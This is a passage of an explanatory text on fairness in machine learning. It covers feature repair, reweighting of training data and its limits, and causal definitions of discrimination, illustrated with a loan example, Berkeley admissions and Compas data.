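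Feldman and colleagues go further and match the whole distribution of a feature across groups. Their method finds each person's rank within their own group, then replaces their value with the one at the same rank in a shared distribution midway between the groups' distributions. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The shared distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The order within each group stays the same. A developer who wants a weaker repair can move each value only part of the way toward its repaired value.

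This method fails on yes-or-no features. Everyone with a "yes" gets one new value and everyone with a "no" gets another, so the feature reveals as much as before. Johndrow and Lum (2017) point out this problem in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* and solve it by breaking ties at random. In the loan example, the bank would rank each group by length of history, order people with equal histories by lottery, and relabel the top 60% of each group as "long", because 60% of all applicants have long histories. This would take the label from 200 people with long histories in group 0 and give it to 200 people with short histories in group 1.

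The table compares this repair with keeping or deleting credit history, for a bank that lends whenever repayment is more likely than default. Figures for group 0 come first.

| | Keep | Delete | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 80% / 40% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 60% |
| Correct decisions | 75% / 75% | 65% / 45% | 65% / 65% |
| Reliable applicants who get a loan | 92% / 67% | 100% / 100% | 69% / 78% |
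| Loans that default, both groups together | 25% | 45% | 33% |

The repair achieves demographic parity and loses half as much accuracy as deletion. But the equal-opportunity gap now favours group 1, and the scores are no longer calibrated by group. Of the applicants labelled "long", 75% repay in group 0 and 58% in group 1. Some individual decisions also depend on chance, though Johndrow and Lum reduce this by averaging predictions over 50 random versions of the data. The bank must also know each applicant's group to carry out the repair.

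### Repairing several features together

Repairing features one by one can leave a proxy intact if it depends on a combination of features. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" for half the people in each group. The two answers always match in group 0 and never match in group 1. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so repairing it changes nothing, but the two features together reveal the group exactly.

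Johndrow and Lum therefore repair features in a chain. They adjust the first feature for the protected attribute, the second for the attribute and the repaired first feature, and so on. Each repaired feature keeps only what the attribute and the earlier repaired features cannot predict. In a simulation with two features, repairing the features separately left one group with many more very high predictions than the other, while repairing them in a chain made the two groups' distributions of predictions almost identical.

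They then applied the chain to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, the source of the Compas dataset. They used age, sex and four counts of past charges or offences to predict whether a person would be rearrested within two years. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) gave black defendants much higher risk scores even without race as an input. After the repair, the scores had nearly the same distribution for every racial group, and AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71.

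AUC fell only slightly, but the results for each group changed more. Among black defendants who were not rearrested, the share wrongly classified as high-risk fell from 24% to 18%. Among white defendants who were not rearrested, it rose from 13% to 22%. High-risk predictions also became less comparable between groups. Of the defendants predicted to be high-risk, 75% of black defendants and 63% of white defendants were rearrested, compared with 71% and 67% before. Johndrow and Lum accept these changes because they consider arrests a racially biased measure of crime, which makes accuracy against arrest records a doubtful standard.

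The chain works only if the developer models each step well. Johndrow and Lum chose a separate statistical model for each of their six features and checked each one by hand, and they advise against automating the process. This would be impractical with hundreds of features. One alternative is to use learned representations, where the developer trains a model to remove group information from all the features at once.

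### The cost in accuracy

In a simple case, the strength of the proxy determines how much predictive signal a repair must remove. Suppose a linear model uses one feature that fully mediates the link between attribute and label. Subtracting each group's average from the feature removes a fraction R² of the label variation that the feature explains, where R² is the squared correlation between feature and attribute. This fraction is one sixth in the loan example, whereas deleting the feature removes all of that variation. As R² approaches 1, the repair removes nearly as much as deletion.

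The effect of repair is less predictable on real datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy separately for people with favourable and unfavourable labels, then averaged the two. Full repair lowered this average from about 74% to 72% on Adult and from about 72% to 50% on German credit, which is no better than guessing. Proxy strength doesn't explain the difference, since Ceccon and colleagues found weaker proxies for age in German credit than for sex in Adult. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the labels. Their method needs values that can be ranked, so they had deleted unordered categories such as relationship before measuring the 74% on Adult. The small drop to 72% therefore leaves out any accuracy lost through that deletion.

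Many lenders refuse to accept even small losses in model performance. One person interviewed by Black and colleagues said modellers would argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". By that standard, a lender would reject every remedy described here, including Sharma's adjustment of education, which reduced performance by 0.002. Another interviewee pointed out that firms may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

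## Why can reweighting the training data fail?

*Reweighting* changes how much each person's record counts during training, without changing the values in the record as feature repair does. It works with almost any type of model and takes very little computing power, which has made it one of the most popular remedies. Kamiran and Calders proposed the standard version in the same paper in which they tested deletion.

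### How the weights work

Every training example with attribute a and label y receives the weight

w(a,y) = P(a)P(y)/P(a,y).

The numerator is the share of examples that would have this combination if attribute and label were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Combinations rarer than independence predicts get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1. Multiplying the actual share by the weight gives P(a)P(y), so the label is independent of the attribute in the weighted data.

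In the loan example, each group makes up half the applicants, and 55% of all applicants repay. If repayment were independent of group, 0.5 × 0.55 = 27.5% of applicants would be in group 0 and repay. The actual share is 32.5%, so these applicants get a weight of 0.275/0.325 = 0.846. The same calculation gives the weights for the other three combinations of group and repayment.

| | Repaid | Did not repay |
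|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.846 | 1.286 |
| Group 1 | 1.222 | 0.818 |

The 650 people in group 0 who repaid now count as 550, and so do the 450 in group 1 who repaid. Both groups have a repayment rate of 55% in the weighted data, so the 20-point gap in the label is gone.

### What the weights leave in place

The link from group to credit history remains after reweighting. In the weighted data, 76% of group 0 and 45% of group 1 have long histories, compared with 80% and 40% before. Credit history also still predicts repayment, with repayment rates of 72% for long histories and 29% for short ones.

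Both arrows of the indirect link remain after reweighting, but the groups repay equally often because the weights add a direct link that has the opposite effect. Among weighted applicants with long histories, 66% of group 0 and 82% of group 1 repay. Among those with short histories, the rates are 18% and 33%.

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens in general. When the attribute affects the label only through a feature, these weights usually make the label depend on the attribute among people with the same feature value. A developer therefore cannot treat the weighted data as if weighting had removed an arrow from the causal diagram.

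The effect on the bank depends on whether its model receives the group as an input. A group-aware model can use the new direct link, and its scores change much more than those of a group-blind model, which cannot use the link and so averages over the two groups.

| Group 0 / group 1 | No weights | Weights, group-blind | Weights, group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a long history | 75% / 75% | 72.1% / 72.1% | 66% / 82% |
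| Score for a short history | 25% / 25% | 28.7% / 28.7% | 18% / 33% |
| Average score of real applicants | 65% / 45% | 63% / 46% | 57% / 53% |
| Gap in average score | 20 points | 17.4 points | 4 points |
| Share who get a loan (cut-off 50%) | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% |

Neither the group-blind model nor the group-aware model changes any lending decisions. The group-blind model leaves most of the gap in place. The group-aware model reduces it to 4 points, which remain because the bank scores its real applicants, whose credit histories differ more than those of the weighted applicants.

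Within each group, reweighting multiplies a group-aware model's odds of repayment by the ratio of the group's two weights, which is 0.846/1.286 = 0.66 for group 0 and 1.222/0.818 = 1.49 for group 1. With a cut-off of 50%, someone in group 0 loses a loan only if their original score was between 50% and 60%, and someone in group 1 gains one only if their original score was between 40% and 50%. Nobody in the loan example scores in either range, so reweighting changes no decisions there. A lender with dozens of features will have many applicants in these ranges, so reweighting will change some of its decisions.

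Reweighting has a more basic problem when a group-blind bank knows only whether each applicant's credit history is long or short. The bank can lend to everyone, to nobody, to people with long histories or to people with short ones. Only the first two rules treat the groups equally, and both ignore credit history, so no choice of weights can produce a rule that uses credit history and treats the groups equally.

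Schrouff and colleagues also construct a case in which reweighting changes nothing. Group and label are two independent coin flips, so every weight equals 1. A feature equals 1 if the label is favourable or the person belongs to group 1, and 0 otherwise. The best group-blind model scores people at 2/3 when the feature is 1 and at 0 when it is 0. The feature is 1 for everyone in group 1 but only half of group 0, so the average scores are 67% for group 1 and 33% for group 0. This is the latent prejudice that Kamishima and colleagues described. Reweighted data generally contain it too, since the features still depend on the attribute while the label no longer does.

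### When balancing the labels is enough

Reweighting does remove the whole gap under one condition: among people with the same label, the features must have the same distribution in every group. The groups' features then differ only because their labels do. In the weighted data, the distribution of features in group a is

P(x | a, Y=1)P(Y=1) + P(x | a, Y=0)P(Y=0).

Under the condition, a drops out of both terms and the features no longer reveal the group. Xi and Yu (2025) prove in *FairReweighing* that a model trained with these weights then also satisfies *equalized odds* on its training data, meaning that its true positive and false positive rates are equal across groups.

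The loan example violates the condition, because among people who repay, 92% of group 0 and 67% of group 1 have long histories. A mediator will usually violate it, because the attribute affects the feature before the label exists. The condition is more plausible when the label produces the features, as when the digit a person means to write determines the shape on the page.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. The model had to decide whether a digit was below 5, and a strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image served as the protected attribute. In the training data, the colour nearly always matched the label. On test images where colour and label were unrelated, the model was right 72% of the time, and its outputs for images with the same label differed by 0.54 between colours. After balancing, accuracy rose to 88% and the difference fell to 0.02.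 The researchers then made the colour depend on the label and the attribute together, which breaks the condition. Balancing now left a difference of 0.55.

Balancing partly worked on a dataset of celebrity photographs, in which about half the women but only 7% of the men have blond hair. It cut the difference between the sexes in a hair-colour classifier from 0.24 to 0.13. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another attribute, which they had not balanced, was also correlated with hair colour.

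Reweighting can still help when the condition fails. Xi and Yu built a synthetic dataset in which men were taller and stronger on average. Height and strength determined how high a person could jump, so sex affected jumping ability only through these two mediators. Their linear model received sex, age and height, but not strength. They measured fairness by how many times as likely a prediction was for one sex as for the other among people who jumped equally high. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Reweighting lowered the ratio from 1.58 to about 1.07.

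This is a large improvement, but two features of the set-up made it easier to achieve. Strength was missing from the data, so part of the mediated link looked direct. The model also received the protected attribute, which it needed to offset the link. The bank's group-blind model has neither advantage.

### The cost to small groups

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) studied who is harmed by reweighting when the true rate of the predicted outcome differs between groups. The outcome could be a disease, in which case a missed case is a sick person whom the model classifies as healthy. They simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 records for each of six combinations of group size and prevalence, and trained six types of classifier with and without weights.

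Reweighting most clearly harmed a group that made up 20% of the population and had a prevalence of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. With logistic regression, it raised the share of the group's cases that the model missed from 31% to 37%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 group members. Across the six classifiers, the increase ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' miss rates from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the small group, which an auditor who looked only at the gap would not have seen. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. With a decision tree, the miss rates were almost equal before reweighting and 4.3 points apart afterward.

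Small groups lose most because the weights pull each group towards the overall prevalence, which lies close to that of the larger group. For a logistic regression that receives the group, reweighting shifts a group's log-odds by

logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1 | A=a),

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The shift was −0.26 when the group with the higher prevalence was the minority, and −0.07 when it was the majority. In the majority case, its miss rate rose by only 2 points.

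In these simulations the features were independent of the group, so the whole link between group and disease was direct, and a model could tell the groups apart only by the group column. The study therefore shows a drawback of reweighting that exists even without proxies, but it doesn't test whether reweighting removes indirect links. Ionescu and colleagues expect that the effects may differ when developers remove race but correlated features still reflect the difference between groups.

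They also point out that many people use reweighting to equalise error rates, although the weights push towards demographic parity. The software's documentation does little to prevent this. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) searched the online documentation of several fairness toolkits. They found that the documentation for reweighting in AI Fairness 360, IBM's widely used toolkit, did not define the fairness the method aims for or mention any guarantee.

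### When the labels are biased

Ionescu and colleagues measured the harm on the assumption that the labels are accurate. If doctors rarely screen a group for a disease, the records will undercount the group's cases, and reweighting may correct the error by raising the group's predicted risk.

At the bank with the biased loan officers, half of the 40-point gap in approvals came from credit history and half from bias. Reweighting lowers the value that a group-blind model gives a long credit history from 58.3 points to 52.6, close to the correct 50. This removes most of the bias that had inflated that value, but the gap in average score falls only from 23.3 points to 21.0.

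A group-aware model overcorrects because the weights are calculated as though the entire gap were bias. The gap in its average scores falls from 40 points to 11, below the 20 that credit history accounts for. Applicants with long histories now score 57% in group 0 and 75% in group 1, whereas the officers had approved 75% and 55% of them, respectively. If the bank requires a score above 60%, it lends to 40% of group 1 and to nobody in group 0. A developer who regards credit history as a legitimate reason for lending could instead calculate the weights separately for long and short histories.

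Reweighting has done well in experiments with damaged training data. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn compared nine fairness methods on four real datasets and a synthetic one in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023). They removed up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's favourable examples, its unfavourable examples, or both. In separate runs, they flipped up to 90% of the group's favourable labels. They left the test data intact. Many of the methods became much less fair or less accurate as the damage grew, but reweighting was one of three that stayed stable.

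The loan example suggests why reweighting can fail. Suppose the bank loses the records of 90% of the people in group 1 who repaid, leaving only 45. The group's repayment rate then appears to be 8%. The formula gives each of the 45 a weight of 5.8, which raises the rate to 44%, close to the true 45%. But it also lowers group 0's rate from 65% to 44%.

Sharma and colleagues prove that the weighted loss on data with missing examples is between α²/4 and 4/α times the ordinary loss on the original data. Here α is the share of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the share of the largest. In the loan example α is 0.54, so the weighted loss could be between 0.07 and 7.4 times the original. This range is too wide to explain the stability in the experiments. A stable method can also still be unfair. Across the different amounts of missing data on Compas, reweighting had larger gaps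 in error rates than the other two stable methods.

### How reweighting compares with other remedies

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) ran a broader comparison on artificial records from a generator with *differential privacy*, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect the generator's output. They tested eight fairness methods on Adult, Compas, census income data from Utah and a synthetic dataset, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

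Reweighting gave the most stable results of the three pre-processing methods. It reduced the demographic-parity gap on every dataset but lowered accuracy moderately and had only a limited effect on equal opportunity. The feature repair method of Feldman and colleagues barely changed anything. Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute this to data that did not meet the method's requirements. Post-processing methods generally offered better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than reweighting did.

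These gains are consistent with the loan example because real datasets contain many people with scores near the cut-off, so even a modest shift in the odds changes some decisions. The pattern also fits what the weights do, since they equalise the rate of favourable labels but barely change how the features relate to the group.

Reweighting did less well in a simulation where features differed strongly between groups. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) generated loan applications from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Members of the advantaged group were more likely to have a job (90% against 70%), a car (80% against 50%) and a house (60% against 30%). The researchers created 16 scenarios by varying the groups' sizes and the amount of explicit prejudice in the loan decisions.

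When the classifier could learn from all the data at once, reweighting never ranked first for fairness among the five options, which included doing nothing. It came second in nine of the 16 scenarios. The improvement in fairness was usually "not substantial", and predictive performance fell in every scenario. Training under a demographic-parity constraint ranked first every time. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and all 16 scenarios use the same simulated economy. But that economy has group-linked features, so this benchmark is the one most similar to the loan example.

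Inácio and colleagues also tried a cruder scheme that gave every member of the disadvantaged group three times the weight of a member of the other group. It never ranked first or second for fairness in the same setting. In the loan example, the scores would stay at 75% and 25% however the bank weighted the groups, because applicants with equal histories repay equally often in both groups.

Balancing only the labels can also make the groups unequal in size. Schrouff and colleagues describe data in which a quarter of the labels are favourable and two groups are equal in size. Everyone with a favourable label belongs to one group, which also has a third of the unfavourable labels. Giving the two labels equal weight raises that group's share of the data from a half to two thirds.

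### Weights that target error rates

In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) designed weights for equalized odds. The standard weights give every group the same mix of labels, which is 55% favourable in the loan example. FairBalance makes the mix half favourable and half unfavourable in every group.

The even split matters because of how logistic regression fits its data. If the model receives the group, its weighted average score in each group equals the weighted share of favourable labels. When that share is one half,

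(average score if Y=1 + average score if Y=0)/2 = 1/2.

The two averages therefore add up to 1 in every group. If true and false positive rates are measured with scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, their sum is the same for all groups. Equalized odds requires more than an equal sum, because one group can have a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than another while the sums are the same.

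In the loan example, people who repay originally score 71% on average in group 0 and 58% in group 1. With FairBalance weights and a group-aware model, they score 58% and 62%, and people who do not repay score 42% and 38%. Within each group, the two averages now add up to 100%. But people with long histories still score above 50% in both groups, and people with short histories still score below it, so the bank lends to exactly the same people as before.

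Yu and colleagues report that, on eight real datasets, FairBalance significantly improved equalized odds with little loss of predictive performance. They assume the labels are correct, and warn that equalized odds can mislead when the labels are wrong.

Even the standard weights sometimes narrow gaps in error rates. When Xi and Yu tried them on a heart-disease dataset, the difference in true positive rates between the sexes fell from 0.12 to 0.01, while accuracy fell from 83% to 81%. On the German credit dataset, the difference rose from 0.02 to 0.03. Their own method extends the weights to outcomes such as a crime rate or a grade average, where an exact value may occur only once. It replaces the probabilities in the formula with estimates of how densely the data cluster around each value.

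Jiang and Nachum's *adaptive reweighing* trains a model, measures how far its predictions violate the chosen fairness measure, adjusts the weights and trains again. Because the weights depend on the model's predictions, the method can detect a gap that remains after the labels have become independent of the group. Sharma and colleagues set it to target equalized odds, and it was one of the two stable methods with smaller gaps than standard reweighting.

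## Which indirect influence counts as unfair, and can data show it?

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Plečko and Bareinboim based their simplified model of admissions on this case. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) lists the results for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

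| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But half the men and only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if men and women had spread their applications across the departments in the same way, the overall admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

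These figures suggest that the departments did not favour men overall, but they don't show whether the outcome was fair. Someone could accept every number in the table and still object to the gap because they believe that schools and families had steered women away from certain subjects, or that the university should have created more places in the departments women preferred.

### Which paths to allow

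The strictest position rejects any direct or indirect influence of the protected attribute on the outcome. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) take as their standard a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the attribute has no causal effect on the label. They say one can justify this standard by assuming that real-world differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. By this standard, department choice would not excuse the gap at Berkeley if sex influenced that choice.

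A more permissive position accepts differences that arise through legitimate features. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders object that methods for removing all differences ignore the part that other attributes, such as education, may explain. In *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) therefore divide the total difference into an explainable part and an illegal part.

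At Berkeley, the explainable part is the gap that would remain if each department admitted men and women at the same rate. If that rate were halfway between each department's actual rates for the two sexes, the six departments together would have admitted 48.0% of the men and 30.3% of the women, so department choice explains 17.7 points. The actual gap was 14.2 points, which leaves an "illegal" part of −3.5 points, a difference in women's favour. By the same calculation, credit history explains half of the approval gap at the bank with the biased loan officers. Both results depend on the assumption that department and credit history are acceptable explanations, which cannot be tested by this calculation.

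Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, express this position as a condition on causal paths. They call a feature *admissible* if it is allowed to influence a decision even though the protected attribute affects the feature. A model meets their standard if every causal path from the attribute to the decision passes through at least one admissible feature. In their example, an employer hiring manual labourers may consider physical strength, but may not prefer a man to a woman of the same strength.

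The most permissive position forbids only influence through features that someone has named as proxies. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) precisely defines both permissive positions.

### Resolving variables and proxies

A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute influences in a way that the person judging the system accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction Ŷ shows *unresolved discrimination* if a chain of arrows all pointing the same way (a directed path) runs from the protected attribute A to Ŷ without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic's viewpoint because every path is suspect until someone justifies it.

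From what they call the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. They use "proxy" for a variable that the attribute influences and that, in the judge's view, should not affect the prediction. A feature can therefore reveal the attribute without being a proxy in this narrower sense. A model shows no *proxy discrimination* based on a proxy P if, for all values p and p′,

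P(Ŷ | do(P=p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P=p′)).

Here do(P=p) means setting P to p for everyone, whatever would normally determine it. This differs from selecting people who already have the value p, because they may differ from everyone else in other ways. A model can use a proxy and still pass if its direct use of the proxy cancels the proxy's influence through other features. Some training methods rely on this cancellation.

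If credit history is a resolving variable in the loan example, the bank's rule has no unresolved discrimination. If it is a proxy, the rule has as much proxy discrimination as possible, since the bank would lend to everyone if all histories were long and to nobody if all were short. If nobody has classified credit history, the skeptic rejects the rule until someone shows that credit history is a resolving variable, while the benevolent judge accepts the rule until someone shows that it is a proxy.

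Other definitions of proxy discrimination also depend on why a model uses a feature. Tschantz describes one by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who require that the model use the feature because it can stand in for the attribute. The bank would use credit history even if the two groups had identical histories, so it does not discriminate by proxy under this definition. After comparing many definitions, Tschantz concluded that the term covers a cluster of related concerns and has no single clear definition.

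### Measuring each kind of influence

Researchers measure the influence along a path using *counterfactuals*, which describe what would have happened under different conditions. Y(a) is the label a person would have if their attribute were a, and M(a′) is the value their mediator would take if their attribute were a′. The *nested counterfactual* Y(a, M(a′)) is the label the person would have if their attribute were a but their mediator were as it would be under a′. At Berkeley, an example is the decision a woman would receive if the university believed she was a man but she applied to the department she would choose as a woman.

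Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use these quantities to define three effects of changing the attribute from a₀ to a₁. They measure the first two among people whose actual attribute is a:

direct effect = P(Y(a₁, M(a₀))=1 | A=a) − P(Y(a₀)=1 | A=a)

indirect effect = P(Y(a₀, M(a₁))=1 | A=a) − P(Y(a₀)=1 | A=a)

spurious effect = P(Y(a₀)=1 | A=a₁) − P(Y(a₀)=1 | A=a₀).

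The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when the attribute changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had anyway. The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when the attribute stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other attribute. The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone had the same attribute, which must come from common causes.

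In the loan example, the effects of changing from group 1 to group 0 can be calculated by assuming no hidden common causes. The baseline repayment rate is group 1's 45%. If people changed group but kept their credit histories, the rate would still be 45%, so the direct effect is 0. If they stayed in group 1 but had group 0's credit histories, the rate would rise to group 0's 65%, so the indirect effect is 0.20. The spurious effect is 0 by assumption. When the outcome is the bank's decision instead of repayment, the indirect effect is 0.40 and the other two are still 0.

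When there are several mediators, a *path-specific effect* changes the attribute along some paths and leaves it unchanged along the rest. Auditors can use such effects to study language models that screen résumés, but they also apply to human decisions. Pulse oximeters, for example, tend to overestimate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients, which may lead doctors to give them too little help with breathing. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how race affected the use of invasive ventilation through oxygen measurements, V, separately from other measurements taken after admission, W. They defined the effect as

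E[Y(Black)] − E[Y(Black, V(White, W(Black)))],

where E denotes the average. Both terms treat the patient as Black in every other respect, but the second gives them the oxygen measurements they would have if they were White. In two large intensive-care datasets, this path had little effect on how many patients received ventilation. It had a larger effect on how long they received it, though the size differed between the datasets. V includes accurate blood tests as well as oximeter readings, so the effect may also reflect real differences in patients' oxygen levels.

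### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the strictest position to individuals. As Leininger and colleagues formulate it, a model is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a)=y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ(a′)=y | X=x, A=a)

for every prediction y, every set of features x and every pair of groups a and a′. A person must have the same chance of each prediction as they would if they had belonged to the other group. Situation testing changes only the attribute recorded for a person. Counterfactual fairness also changes everything that the attribute would have influenced, such as the person's credit history.

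The bank refuses 600 of group 1's 1,000 members because they have short histories. Without hidden common causes, 800 of the 1,000 would have had long histories if they had belonged to group 0. At most 400 of those 800 already have long histories, so at least 400 of the 600 refused members, and possibly all of them, would have had long histories. Between 67% and 100% of the refused members would therefore have received a loan, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

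The data cannot narrow this range, because every value in it fits the observed figures equally well. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) calls a quantity *identifiable* if all causal models with the same graph and the same observed probabilities give it the same value. The share of refused applicants who would have received a loan is not identifiable here, even though the graph is known.

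### When the same data fit different causes

An effect may be identifiable once the graph is known, but its value can still depend on which graph is correct. Makhlouf and colleagues invent a school system that fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes started the year with high marks and the same share of those whose classes started with low marks. In rich neighbourhoods, however, it fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and 7% of those with strong ones. Weak classes are rare there, so this difference barely affects the overall rates. In poor neighbourhoods, the system fires few teachers of either kind.

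Neighbourhood affects both the level of a class and the teacher's chance of being fired, so it is a common cause. The system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had weak classes and 4.4% if they all had strong ones. But if class level determined neighbourhood, neighbourhood would be a mediator, and the total effect of class level on firing would be zero. We know from common sense that class level doesn't determine neighbourhood, but the causal direction may be less obvious in other cases.

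Kilbertus and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, even when the judge has chosen the resolving variables, no test based only on the observed data can always determine whether the best possible predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two scenarios, first constructed by Hardt, Price and Srebro, in which A and Y each take the values −1 and 1.

In the first scenario, A influences a feature X₁, which alone determines the chance that Y = 1. For instance, X₁ might be an applicant's training, which determines whether they are competent. The chance that Y = 1 is σ(2X₁), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A second feature, X₂, equals X₁ − A.

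In the second scenario, A influences Y directly, with Y = 1 for 88% of one group and 12% of the other. X₂ is Y plus random noise, and X₁ is A + X₂. For example, X₂ might be an unbiased test of competence, and X₁ an interviewer's rating that adds a bonus for members of the favoured group.

The best predictor in the second scenario uses A and X₂. By Bayes' rule, the test adds 2X₂ to the log-odds that Y = 1, and the group adds 2A. The total is 2(X₂ + A) = 2X₁, so the predicted chance is σ(2X₁), as in the first scenario. Kilbertus and colleagues also give X₁ the same distribution in both scenarios, so the joint distribution of all the variables, including the prediction, is the same too.

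Suppose X₁ is a resolving variable. In the first scenario, A influences the prediction only through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the second, A influences the prediction directly and through Y and X₂. Neither path passes through X₁, so there is unresolved discrimination. Yet demographic parity, equalized odds and every other measure based on the observed data have the same values in both scenarios.

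The result holds only if A and X₂ have exactly equal weight in the second scenario. Causal researchers often rule out such coincidences by assuming *faithfulness*, under which data could distinguish these two graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors.

The loan example has a similar ambiguity, which doesn't depend on a coincidence. Suppose the region a family comes from influences both its group and its credit history, while group membership influences neither credit history nor repayment. The table of applicants could be the same, but the whole 20-point gap would be spurious instead of indirect.

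### Ranges instead of exact answers

*Partial identification* estimates the range of values that fit the data and the causal assumptions, such as the 67% to 100% above. In Rho and colleagues' method, software first finds causal graphs compatible with the data. Analysts then discard graphs that contradict what they already know, such as any in which a criminal record influences a person's age. For each remaining graph, the program draws thousands of complete causal models that fit the data, including models with hidden common causes. It calculates the effect in each and reports the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

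Rho and colleagues applied the method to defendants' Compas risk scores. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score, and the estimated spurious effect was between 23 and 28 points. The ranges for sex and age were much wider. Men were 6 points more likely than women to receive a high score, but the indirect effect could be anywhere from −2 to 17 points and the spurious effect from −13 to 15. For age, the spurious effect could be anywhere from −26 to 32 points.

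The narrow range for race is less informative than it looks because the graph that Rho and colleagues used assumes race has no influence on a person's criminal record, charge or score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero, and the spurious effect must equal the observed gap. Yet in an earlier example, they suggest that judges may treat the same action more strictly because of racial bias. Adding an arrow from race to criminal record to represent this bias could turn part of the spurious effect into an indirect one.

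Under their graph, Compas also satisfies counterfactual fairness for race despite the 25-point gap, because that definition ignores common causes. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect on an algorithm's output should still count as unfair, particularly when nobody knows all the variables that produce it. Leininger and colleagues avoid this case by assuming the protected attribute has no causes in the graph, which rules out common causes.

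### Can sex or race be separated from its effects?

Each of these calculations relies on being able to change one part of a causal graph without changing the rest, an assumption called *modularity*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that modularity fails for social categories such as sex and race. In their view, many supposed effects of these categories are *constitutive*, meaning that they help make the category what it is. Similarly, hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule, but they don't cause it the way a thrown rock causes a window to break.

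Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the difference with Catholicism. Suppose all Catholics stopped attending Sunday Mass and went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead. In a modular graph, an analyst could change this one practice and leave everything else about being Catholic unchanged. They object that this would change the category itself, because Catholicism is partly made up of its practices.

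They make the same argument about Berkeley. People associate mathematics with men, and this association is part of what sex means socially. If men and women applied to mathematics departments at equal rates, sex would mean something different, so we might learn little about discrimination in our world from its effect on admissions in that one.

The same social patterns explain why sex discrimination is wrong in a distinctive way. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but the act is not wrong in the same way, because earlobes have no wider social significance. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the usual grounds for separating the direct effect of sex from its indirect effects do not hold. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a social group, which people could use to debate when acting on group membership is wrong.

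Defenders of causal models, including Judea Pearl and Clark Glymour, reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. This answers the practical difficulty of changing someone's sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether the imagined change has a clear meaning.

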